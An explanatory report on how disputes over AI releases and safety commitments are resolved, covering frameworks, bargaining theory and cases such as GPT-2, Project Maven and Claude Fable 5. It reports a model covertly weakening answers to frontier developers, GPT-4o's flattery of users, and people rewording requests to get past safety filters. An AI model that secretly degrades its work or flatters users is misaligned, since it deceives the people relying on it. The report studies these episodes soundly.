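# How public disputes over AI model releases and safety commitments are resolved

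## What the disputes are about and who takes part

Companies that build large AI models mostly decide for themselves when to release one, meaning when to make it available to everyone or to a chosen group outside the company. Since 2023, the leading developers have also published promises about how they will decide, which cover the dangers they will test for and what they will do if a test goes badly. Disputes begin when an employee or an outsider publicly claims that a decision was wrong or that a company broke a promise. Some companies have backed down, and some have privately agreed terms with a government. Judges and legislators have decided other disputes, and a fair number have faded when the next model came out.

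### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first detailed ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found much the same dangers in all three, among them help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or automate AI research. In a later edition, METR counted twelve such policies and added companies including Amazon, the South Korean firm Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices but has not published a framework, according to METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

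These documents centre on thresholds, levels of capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Some safeguards limit what a model will do, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. Others limit who can use it, for example by protecting the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the filter.

In an invented example, a developer's framework says that before each release it will ask forty people with no training in biology to plan the cultivation of a dangerous virus, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine. If the group with the model gets at least twice as many steps right, the model has reached the threshold, and the company must put a filter in front of it and keep the weights on machines that only thirty named employees can reach. The next model produces a ratio of 2.3. The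 company adds the filter, restricts access to the weights and releases the model with a system card (some developers call it a model card), which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card includes the 2.3 ratio, a description of the filter, and the number of times testers got past it.

A company first publishes a framework that covers all its future models, then releases each system card with the model it describes. Outsiders compare the two to check whether the company kept its word.

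Real thresholds are rarely this clear-cut. METR noted that the first three frameworks required safeguards when a model *approached* a threshold. The developer judges whether a model is approaching one, usually from tests that it designed and ran.

### Three kinds of dispute

The invented model could land its developer in three separate quarrels.

Suppose a security researcher finds that rewording a question gets it past a model's safety filter. She will say that the company released the model too early or too freely. To support that claim, she needs evidence of how much the model really helps, how many people would misuse it, and what harm would result. All of this is uncertain, and the company holds most of the data.

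A virologist working on vaccines, whose questions the filter also blocks, may complain instead that the company has withheld or restricted the model too much. His evidence is no easier to find, because the harm from a restriction is spread over many people who never learn what they could have done with the model. Governments can also take this side when they want a capability that the developer refuses to supply.

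If the company raised the required ratio from 2 to 2.5 two weeks before release, a model at 2.3 would no longer reach the threshold and would need no filter. Anyone who kept the old text could then accuse the company of weakening its promise. Unlike the other two accusations, this one rests on documents, so a critic can prove it even if nobody has been harmed. Likewise, a company can keep a very weak promise and still release something dangerous.

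In practice people mix these accusations. Someone who believes a release was reckless has good reason to argue instead that the company broke a promise, because that is easier to prove. A company accused of breaking a promise can reply that the old rule was too restrictive. Evidence that settles one of the three claims often doesn't settle the others, so it helps to ask which one is being argued.

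### The parties

In a survey of social science research on controversies, Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards describe a group politics approach, in which the analyst lists the groups involved and asks what resources each can mobilise, such as money, political power, supporters, status or scientific authority. They consider it best suited to disputes where the groups are easy to identify and the science can be interpreted in several ways, and disputes over AI releases meet both conditions.

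Developers start with the most leverage. They hold the model and the test results, and they write the safety framework and can rewrite it. They can also cut off a customer, lobby a legislature or sue a government.

Employees of AI developers have information that outsiders lack. They can object internally, sign an open letter, resign and explain why, or take what they know to a regulator or a journalist. Employers can dismiss them or use confidentiality agreements, though a developer that depends on a small pool of specialists cannot do so freely.

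Watchdog groups are non-governmental organisations that compare what developers do with what they promised. They cannot compel anyone to act, but journalists, regulators and legislators can use their comparisons. METR keeps its index of frameworks for a related purpose, to allow "more dialogue, comparison, and critique", and adds that listing a document does not mean endorsing it.

A single customer who leaves has no effect on a company, but thousands leaving at once do. A very large customer, such as a defence ministry, can also bargain over individual terms. Rivals can make another company's caution pointless by releasing a comparable model, and they can take in its dissatisfied customers and staff. They can also adopt the same commitment, which makes it easier for everyone to keep.

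Public authorities also take part. Regulators can demand documents and open investigations. In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can do the same and can also sue. Where a company needs an authority's consent, the authority can withhold it until the company makes written promises, called undertakings. Legislators can summon executives to hearings and write new laws, though they usually do so slowly and while developers lobby them. Courts can rule only when somebody brings a case, and only on the question it raises, but both companies and governments must obey their rulings.

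How much a developer gives up depends largely on what each of these parties can cost it.

### An early case: GPT-2 in 2019

One dispute, from 2019, involved a model that is tiny by present standards. It is still useful to study because people made most of today's arguments before safety frameworks existed.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for not releasing the trained model. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Part of the research community objected that nobody could check the claims about the model without access to it, and the warnings looked to them like advertising.

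OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four stages from February to November, each with a larger model than the last. Irene Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that this left time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI recorded in its six-month review that a developer named Adam King had built a public website where anyone could try the models released so far. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, published a conversational demonstration based on GPT-2 but withheld its own large version. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did the same with GROVER, a similar model. OpenAI also testified in Congress about synthetic media.

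ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported that the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November. Other groups had released bigger models by then. OpenAI acknowledged this but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

It is hard to say who won. If no flood of machine-written propaganda followed, that could mean either that caution worked or that the danger was exaggerated from the start. No one could accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule, because it had set no threshold for withholding or releasing the model. The argument was entirely about whether the company had judged well, and larger models from elsewhere left little to argue about.

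### How a controversy ends

Scholars who study science call the end of a controversy its closure. *Scientific Controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987) collects essays on how disputes over applied science end. The book follows four public disputes over whether the drug Laetrile works against cancer, whether homosexuality is a disease, how strict workplace safety standards should be, and whether to use nuclear power. The contributors argue that ethical, economic and political interests shaped each debate along with the facts. The *Preface* extends this point to disputes that look purely scientific, even the one over continental drift.

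In the opening chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp insists that closure is an outcome, not a process. He also complains that ordinary usage blurs an important difference between a controversy that ends because someone has resolved it and one that ends without reaching resolution or truth. He therefore separates five senses of the term. The right-hand column below adds the closest kind of ending in AI disputes for each.

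| Type of closure | What ends the controversy | Nearest ending in AI disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Evidence and reasoning show that one side is correct | Outside evaluators gain access and test the disputed claim |
| Consensus | The parties come to share a view, whether or not it is correct | The company reverses its decision and nobody defends it any more |
| Procedure | A body with authority decides under agreed rules | A court rules or a legislature passes a law |
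| Negotiation | The parties accept terms that each can live with | A government or regulator settles with the company |
| Loss of interest | Attention moves elsewhere | A rewritten commitment stands because critics stop contesting it |

Some cases fit these categories only loosely. A company that reverses a decision may still believe it was right, so the consensus can exist only in public. A regulator that gives its consent in exchange for undertakings is negotiating within a procedure. The GPT-2 dispute belongs in the bottom row, although OpenAI's timetable made its ending look more orderly than that placement suggests.

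Only the first row requires anyone to find out who was right. In 1974, for example, the members of the American Psychiatric Association voted on whether to uphold the removal of homosexuality from their list of disorders. A vote can establish a profession's official position, but it is a strange way to find out whether something is a disease.

Sound argument rarely resolves these disputes alone because they involve more than knowledge. Martin and Richards credit Engelhardt and Caplan with the idea that a lasting controversy is really two disputes, one over knowledge and a social one over everything else. Experiments can in principle settle the dispute over knowledge, while the social dispute may go on indefinitely. In AI, how much a model helps a novice with a virus is a question of knowledge. Testing will not settle how much help is too much, or whether a private company should be the one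 to decide.

Even the part of a dispute that concerns knowledge may close for reasons other than evidence. Martin and Richards illustrate this with the chemist Linus Pauling, who claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could control cancer. Two controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, were negative. On a conventional reading, these results settled the dispute. Sociologists of the constructivist school, who look for the social causes of accepted beliefs as well as rejected ones, argue that the clinic's researchers designed the trials around their own theory of how a cancer drug should work. In their account, the dispute closed because Pauling lost his professional platform and his opponents blocked further trials.

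Pauling's case is relevant even to readers who don't side with him. A developer that designs and runs its own threshold test and publishes the result controls both the research and how it reaches the public. This is a fair argument for involving outsiders, though it does not show that the developer's result is wrong. Martin and Richards point out that the constructivist approach also has a weakness, because treating both sides alike gives the challengers more credibility than they would otherwise have.

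The group politics approach has a different weakness. It works while a dispute is active but has little to offer once open contention stops. This is awkward for AI disputes, because private settlement (terms agreed in talks closed to the public) and loss of interest both remove the dispute from public view just when one would want to know what was agreed and whether anyone is keeping to it.

### What sociologists of AI controversies have found

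A smaller body of research deals with AI directly. In *AI as super-controversy*, Marres, Castelle and colleagues (2024) consulted a wide circle of British experts on the controversies that AI had caused in society. The work is part of the Shaping AI project, which also held a workshop where about 35 people from science, government, industry, activism and the arts went through dossiers on selected controversies in small groups and tried to describe the "shape" of each (Shaping AI, 2023). Shaping AI's main finding, which helps explain the label "super-controversy", is that between 2012 and 2022 people argued about structural problems of general-purpose AI itself as well as particular uses, such as facial recognition in schools and by the police. The structural problems included lack of transparency, misinformation, machine bias, the taking of data without consent, the exploitation of workers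 and environmental costs.

The same research network has since widened the inquiry. In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) consulted experts in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada to look for controversies that were important but possibly overlooked. In *The shape-shifter*, Gobbo, Marres and colleagues (2026) asked how to get from the AI controversies that people currently have to the ones they need. This implies that the loudest dispute may not be the most important. A special issue of the journal *Big Data & Society* took a similar approach. According to a summary by Human-IST (2025), a research institute in Fribourg, its editors wanted to connect AI controversies with the social frictions and political tensions that those controversies produce, conceal, mirror or amplify.

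*Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism*, a preprint based on traces of the debate in the media, interprets the debate as political conflict displaced onto AI. It disputes that this is a controversy over technology, in which rival publics argue about a shared object. If the preprint is correct, a company could concede every point about a release and people would direct their anger at something else.

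These studies are a limited guide to how disputes end, because they rest largely on what experts considered important and the consultations covered a decade that ended before the first safety frameworks appeared. METR found that the early frameworks addressed weapons, cyberattacks and models acting or doing research on their own, none of which is among the examples that Shaping AI listed. Critics who worry about biological weapons can hold a developer to a published threshold, but those who worry about exploited workers or data taken without consent will find little in the frameworks to cite.

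## How a dispute becomes public and why a company gives way

Before anyone can hold a developer to its safety framework, somebody has to notice a problem and tell people outside the company. How the news gets out affects what critics can prove, and therefore how much pressure they can put on the developer.

### Routes to publicity

A dispute can most easily become public through a company's own documents. Researchers and journalists read system cards closely when they come out. A reader who finds an awkward passage can post a screenshot within minutes, and the company can hardly deny its own words. The dispute over a hidden restriction in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 started with such a passage.

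Watchdog groups work more slowly. They compare successive versions of a company's safety framework or check a model's system card against it, and sometimes find that the company hasn't published a card. These comparisons can show that a company changed or ignored its framework, but they rarely show why, and people then tend to argue about the company's explanation.

Outsiders also learn little from documents about what a company chose to leave out, so they depend on staff, who can leak or resign. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported on 16 February that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within the past week, warning of risks. People more readily believe a warning from someone who has just given up a well-paid job. But the public mostly learns from a resignation that someone with inside knowledge was worried, and may learn little about what that person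 saw.

Confidentiality agreements can keep employees' concerns from becoming public. In 2024, The Hill reported on a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous. They wrote that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked developers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk.

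An open letter shows the public how many people share a complaint. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the statement had 1,134 signatories at launch and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as a way to slow development if that ever became necessary.

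A user of the code-sharing site GitHub saved a copy of the list of signatories on the first day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It contained 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so fewer than a quarter of the signatories hid their names, compared with nearly half in 2024. Signing was probably safer this time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed too, and a day later the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

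A government can also make a dispute public by announcing an order, as the United States did with its export controls of June 2026. Unlike anything described above, an order requires the company to respond even if the public takes no interest.

### Pressing a company directly

Critics who want a developer to change course can ask a legislature or regulator to compel it. They can also go directly to the company, which the economist David Baron calls private politics. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) describes an activist who tries to change a firm's production practices to benefit people whose interests the activist supports. The activist's influence comes from the possibility that the public will support the cause, so a credible threat may be enough without an actual boycott or walkout.

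Baron (2003) describes a Greenpeace campaign against Coca-Cola over HFCs, greenhouse gases that the company used in refrigeration. The campaign was unrelated to Coke's price or to competition from Pepsi, but Coca-Cola faced the prospect of international media attention and announced that it would stop using the gases by the 2004 Athens Olympics.

Baron distinguishes three reasons a firm might make such a change: it expects to profit, it is altruistic, or an activist has threatened it. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applied. For example, a developer that restores a safeguard after a week of criticism may have feared losing sales, or its managers may have agreed with the criticism.

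*The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) distinguishes between activists' confrontational and cooperative strategies. A watchdog group that publicizes that a developer has broken a promise is using confrontation, while an outside evaluator who tests models by agreement is cooperating and could lose access if the relationship deteriorates.

In Baron's terms, the 2024 staff letter was private politics because it made demands of the developers, while "Pacing the Frontier" was public politics because it made its request to Washington. The employers also approved of the second letter, so it is weak evidence that staff can force a company to give way, even though it had nearly ninety times as many signatories as the first.

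### When conceding is the cheaper choice

A company that faces a demand can compare two costs. Let *c* be the cost of conceding, *p* the chance that the pressure succeeds if the company refuses, and *h* the harm the company would then suffer. In the simplest version of the theory, the company concedes when

*c* < *p* × *h*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a watchdog group wants a company to delay a model by six months to finish its safety tests. Each month of delay would cost the company $10 million in lost profit, so *c* is $60 million. If the company refuses, the group will campaign among its business customers. The campaign has a 20 per cent chance of success (*p*), and success would cost the company $200 million in cancelled contracts (*h*). The expected loss from refusing, *p* × *h*, is $40 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the company refuses.

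The company would still pay up to $40 million to end the campaign, which is what a four-month delay would cost it. The critics also have a minimum they would accept. Suppose they value a successful campaign, as a warning to other developers, as much as a six-month delay. A 20 per cent chance of success is then worth 1.2 months of delay to them. Subtracting 0.2 months for the staff and money the campaign would take leaves one month, so they would prefer any longer delay to a fight. Both sides would therefore accept any delay between one and four months, and the length they agree on depends on how well each bargains.

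The table changes one number at a time.

| Invented case | Cost of six months' delay (*c*) | Expected loss from refusing (*p* × *h*) | Most the company would accept | Least the critics would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60m | 20% × $200m = $40m | 4 months | 1 month |
| The company had promised the tests in writing | $60m | 35% × $200m = $70m | All 6 months | 1.9 months |
| A share offering is pending | $60m | 20% × $400m = $80m | All 6 months | 1 month |
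| A rival is about to release a similar model | $120m | 20% × $200m = $40m | 2 months | 1 month |
| The rival agrees to delay as well | $30m | 20% × $200m = $40m | All 6 months | 1 month |

A published promise mainly raises *p*, because critics can more easily prove that a company broke a promise than that its model is dangerous. The critics' minimum also rises, because they now expect more from a fight. How much *p* rises depends on the wording. A broken promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to prove than a broken promise to finish four named tests.

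A pending share offering raises *h*, because a scandal could lower the price investors pay. But it can also make delay more expensive, since investors want to see a new product. If each month of delay now cost $25 million, the company would accept only about three months, even with the larger *h*. An offering therefore gives critics more leverage to demand something that costs little, such as publishing a missing report, than to demand that the company hold back its main product.

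Rivals can make a company more or less likely to give way. In Baron's working paper of the same title (2000), private politics also changes firms' competitive positions in an industry, so a campaign against one firm affects the strategies of the others. A developer that delays alone may permanently lose customers to a competitor. According to Axios, the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that no developer could realistically slow down alone. In the terms of the rule, *c* is too high for any company acting alone but would fall if all of them acted together. That would explain why employers could endorse a letter asking a government to help slow their own work.

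The rule assumes that a concession ends the dispute, but giving way to one group may encourage the next. It also treats *p* and *h* as known, although the parties often disagree about them. If the company in the starting case thought the campaign had only a 5 per cent chance, it would offer at most one month. If the critics thought the chance was 30 per cent, they would want at least 1.6 months. No delay would then satisfy both, and they would fight in public even though each side was acting sensibly on its own estimate.

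### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

When a government or a regulator is involved, each side also has to consider what a court would do. The standard account of this is Mnookin and Kornhauser's (1979) paper on divorce, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*. Most couples never asked a judge to decide anything, and estimates at the time suggested that fewer than one divorce in ten involved a dispute contested in court. Mnookin and Kornhauser concluded that divorce law mainly provides a framework within which couples make their own arrangements.

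The law still matters, because it determines what happens if the talks fail. Mnookin and Kornhauser imagine a rule that always gives mothers custody and gives fathers two weekends a month. Neither parent would accept a deal worse than that, so the rule gives each of them "bargaining chips". The parents may still agree on something quite different. A father who wants more time with the children can offer more money, and a mother who finds full custody a burden may accept less money in return for help.

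Real legal standards are vaguer, and that uncertainty affects what each side will accept. Mnookin and Kornhauser compare a certain half share of custody with a coin toss for all of it. A parent who fears losing the toss will accept less than half to avoid it. Similarly, if a court had an even chance of upholding a government order that would cost a company $300 million (another invented figure), a company that cared only about its average loss would pay up to $150 million to settle. One that feared it might not survive the loss would pay more. A government that doubts its legal power also has reason to accept less than it asked for, since a defeat would weaken its position against every other developer.

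Settling is also cheaper and faster than going to trial. Mnookin and Kornhauser cite the legal fees, the strain of a hearing and the delay. In contested Connecticut divorces, parties who were ready for trial waited at least a year for a date. By then, an AI developer may have replaced the model in dispute.

The talks don't have to be secret, but both sides have reasons to keep them private. A company can offer a safeguard privately without admitting that the model needed one. It can show officials test results that would embarrass it or help an attacker if published. Officials can drop a demand they made in public without looking weak. Each side can also make an offer and withdraw it before its supporters, investors or rivals hear of it. Public pressure and private settlement therefore go together, because pressure makes the company willing to concede more and private talks are the easiest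 place to work out how much.

Parties who do not trust each other can also split a deal into small steps. Mnookin and Kornhauser explain why divorced fathers might prefer monthly support payments to a lump sum. If the mother blocks visits, the father can stop paying, and if he stops paying, she can make visits difficult. The law forbids most of this retaliation, but it is quicker than going back to court. A government and a developer could do the same by widening a model's release in stages, each depending on whether the company has kept its word so far.

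The comparison with divorce also shows a weakness of private deals. The children have a great deal at stake but take no part in the negotiations. A judge is supposed to protect them, but Mnookin and Kornhauser found that judges mostly approve whatever the parents bring, partly because nobody gives the court damaging information once the parents agree. In one English study, courts changed where a child lived in only 0.6 per cent of uncontested cases. Mnookin and Kornhauser still favour giving parents wide freedom, arguing that parents know their children better than a judge does. That argument is much weaker for AI. A developer may know its model better than anyone, but there is no reason to assume it will put the interests of the people exposed to the model ahead of its own.

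Later research has questioned how strongly the law shapes private talks. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which draws on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, hypothesizes that the effect depends on how people frame their claim, how their lawyers take part and whom they turn to for information. Large developers and governments both have expert lawyers, so the law probably affects their talks more than it affects an ordinary divorce. But where no statute clearly covers the disputed model, even expert lawyers can only guess what a court would do.

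### What boycotts reveal about concessions

The rule of *c* < *p* × *h* is hard to test because companies do not publish their estimates of *p*. Boycotts are the nearest thing to a large sample. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, the sociologist King (2008) examined why some boycotted corporations concede and others do not. In his model, a boycott threatens both tangible resources, such as revenue, and intangible ones, such as reputation.

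According to King's later summary of the results in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), companies were most likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and the effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. King adds in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little impact on sales. So *h* seems to consist mostly of damage to a company's reputation, and *p* depends heavily on press coverage.

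King estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts succeed, based on his 2008 study and earlier work by Monroe Friedman. The 2011 study used US boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and measured disruption by falls in the target's share price and coverage in national newspapers. A summary by the Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches, describes a sample of 133 boycotts against 177 firms. About 25 per cent produced a concession. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5 per cent after the announcement and by 0.7 per cent for each further day of national coverage.

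Formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought a boycott more coverage but had no effect on the share price. Well-regarded companies held up better in the stock market at first but attracted more press. According to Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers*, boycotts of firms with strong reputations received about 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of firms with none. A developer that advertises its concern for safety should expect similar attention when it appears to break a promise.

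The 25 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI developer will back down, because the samples contain only boycotts that national newspapers noticed, and campaigns that nobody noticed probably failed more often. "Some concession" also includes very cheap ones, such as withdrawing an advertisement, which costs a car maker far less than withholding its best model costs an AI developer. In 2001, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would raise its minority-spending budget by 35 per cent.

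The sources of pressure differ too. The boycotts King studied targeted listed companies, often with well-known consumer brands, but a campaign cannot move the share price of a developer whose shares do not trade. Such a developer may worry more about its specialists and government customers than about individual subscribers. Boycotts were also rarer in those years. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) counted only 213 in the six largest US newspapers between 1990 and 2007, and argued that the later surge was probably overwhelming the public and making each boycott less effective.

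Companies can also respond by advertising their good works, such as disaster relief or support for education, without either conceding or standing firm. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied press releases of this kind, which they call prosocial claims. They paired each of 221 cases of a listed company facing a boycott between 1990 and 2005 with a similar company that faced none, then counted prosocial claims in the six months before and after the boycott's announcement.

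The average number of prosocial press releases rose from 2.4 to 3.4 among the boycotted companies and fell slightly among the matched companies. After allowing for each company's other press releases, the estimated rate was about 58 per cent higher than it would have been without the boycott. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12 per cent higher rate. Companies with strong reputations generally responded more, unless they had already published many prosocial claims, which seem to have made them feel protected.

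McDonnell and King did not measure concessions, so their study does not show how often good publicity replaced a real change. But none of the press releases after a boycott mentioned the boycott. Writing about other things let the companies repair their image without admitting that the critics had a point. In the rule's terms, such publicity is a cheap way to reduce *h*, whether or not the company also changes the practice behind the complaint. A developer accused of skipping a promised test could announce a grant for safety research and still not run the test.

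## Companies that reverse a decision on their own

Some disputes end within days because the company changes its decision, with no sign that it negotiated with anyone. Anthropic did this in June 2026 over its model Claude Fable 5. It gave its critics one thing they wanted but kept the restriction many of them had objected to.

### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but comes with extra safeguards. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screened each request for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice.

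On page 13 of the 319-page card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give weaker answers to people developing frontier models, the most capable kind, and that this "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) copied it out. The restriction covered work such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that spread training over many machines. To weaken an answer, Anthropic could rewrite the request before the model processed it, steer the model's internal calculations, or make small changes to its weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

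Anthropic gave two reasons in the card. It worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, although it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical restriction would work even on people who ignored the ban.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the backlash began within hours and included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on models that anyone can download, objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned" and wrote that he could not trust it for his own work. He accepted that Anthropic was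 entitled to use its visible filters and asked why it had not built one for AI research too.

Other critics attacked the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, expected the restriction to hold back people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that developers use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

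Anthropic reversed its decision late on Wednesday, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be able to see this. Developers whose programs call the model through the API would get a refusal with a reason. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic also explained why it had originally chosen a hidden safeguard, in a post that Willison reproduced. It had wanted to release the model quickly without blocking many harmless requests. A visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against people who reword a request until the notice stops appearing. A hidden one can also be aimed more narrowly.

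Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this logic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* but thinks Anthropic overlooked the users whom the restriction would never affect. He guesses that a hidden restriction might affect only 3 requests in 10,000 but make users suspicious of 300, because any odd answer about machine learning could be sabotage. He argues that this would do more damage than a visible filter that stops 30. Users cannot tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one, so the suspicion would be hard to dispel.

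### What Anthropic conceded and what it kept

Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. People who ask Fable 5 for help with frontier development still get a weaker model or a refusal. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, so the filter may catch more people than the hidden version did. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The change also didn't address Howard's objection, because Anthropic can still use its best model however it likes.

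Anthropic's public justification also changed. In the card, it had written about other AI developers in general. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who added a national security reason, saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up. This is a more popular reason for a restriction than keeping competitors away from a product, though both may be true.

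On 11 June Anthropic published a revised card with a changelog that records the replacement. The revised passage on the restriction no longer contains the estimate of 0.03 per cent, so comparing the two versions requires a copy of the earlier one, such as Willison's.

The change has lasted so far, although a government order over a different safeguard took the model offline from 12 June until the end of the month, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1, still lists a narrow set of frontier development tasks that trigger a visible switch to another model. The company's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, has a named refusal category for these tasks. As of September 2026,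 Anthropic charges for requests that this filter refuses before any answer begins. The company says that the charge discourages large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that the filter rarely stops harmless requests.

A recorded model switch can still be hard to notice. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

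Users also cannot fully check the promise, because the absence of a notice does not prove that the filter left an answer alone. In a note of 11 June, Lambert credited Anthropic for its speed but said the change did not fully repair the trust the company had broken. Critics had learned of the hidden restriction only because Anthropic disclosed it. Another developer could conclude from the episode that it should drop such a plan, or that it should keep the plan and leave it out of the system card.

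### Three earlier reversals

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 took much longer. The US Defense Department had started Maven the year before to identify objects in drone footage automatically. On 6 March the technology site Gizmodo reported that Google was supplying AI for it. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and to promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June, 87 days after the report, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

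A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The staff had therefore won their immediate demand and most of their general one.

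On 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after making the pledge, Google removed the list from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law. These terms allow military work that the old list ruled out. Because Google had made the commitment alone, it could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement, as other developers have done with parts of their safety frameworks.

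OpenAI took six days to reverse its departure terms. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the clause. On 22 May Piper published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, some of them signed by Altman. On 23 May OpenAI released former employees from the promise, except those to whom it had made the same promise, and removed it from its standard departure papers.

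Former staff were still bound by confidentiality, which was the main complaint in the staff letter that followed less than two weeks later. OpenAI seems to have honored the release. In April 2025 twelve former employees openly filed a court brief against the company's plans to restructure, and there is no public record of OpenAI trying to enforce the old promise against anyone.

The fastest reversal among these older cases concerned a model's behaviour. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and encouraging harmful decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In an account published on 2 May, it said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Its standard tests and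 a trial with a small group of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking future releases.

OpenAI never restored the flattering update, but many users were attached to GPT-4o itself and protested when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite new protests. By the company's own count, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

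| Case | Time from publicity to reversal | What the company gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Less than 2 days | Concealment of the restriction | The restriction |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | 3 days | The new version | The model in its earlier version |
| OpenAI's departure terms, 2024 | 6 days | The ban on criticism | Confidentiality duties and mutual agreements |
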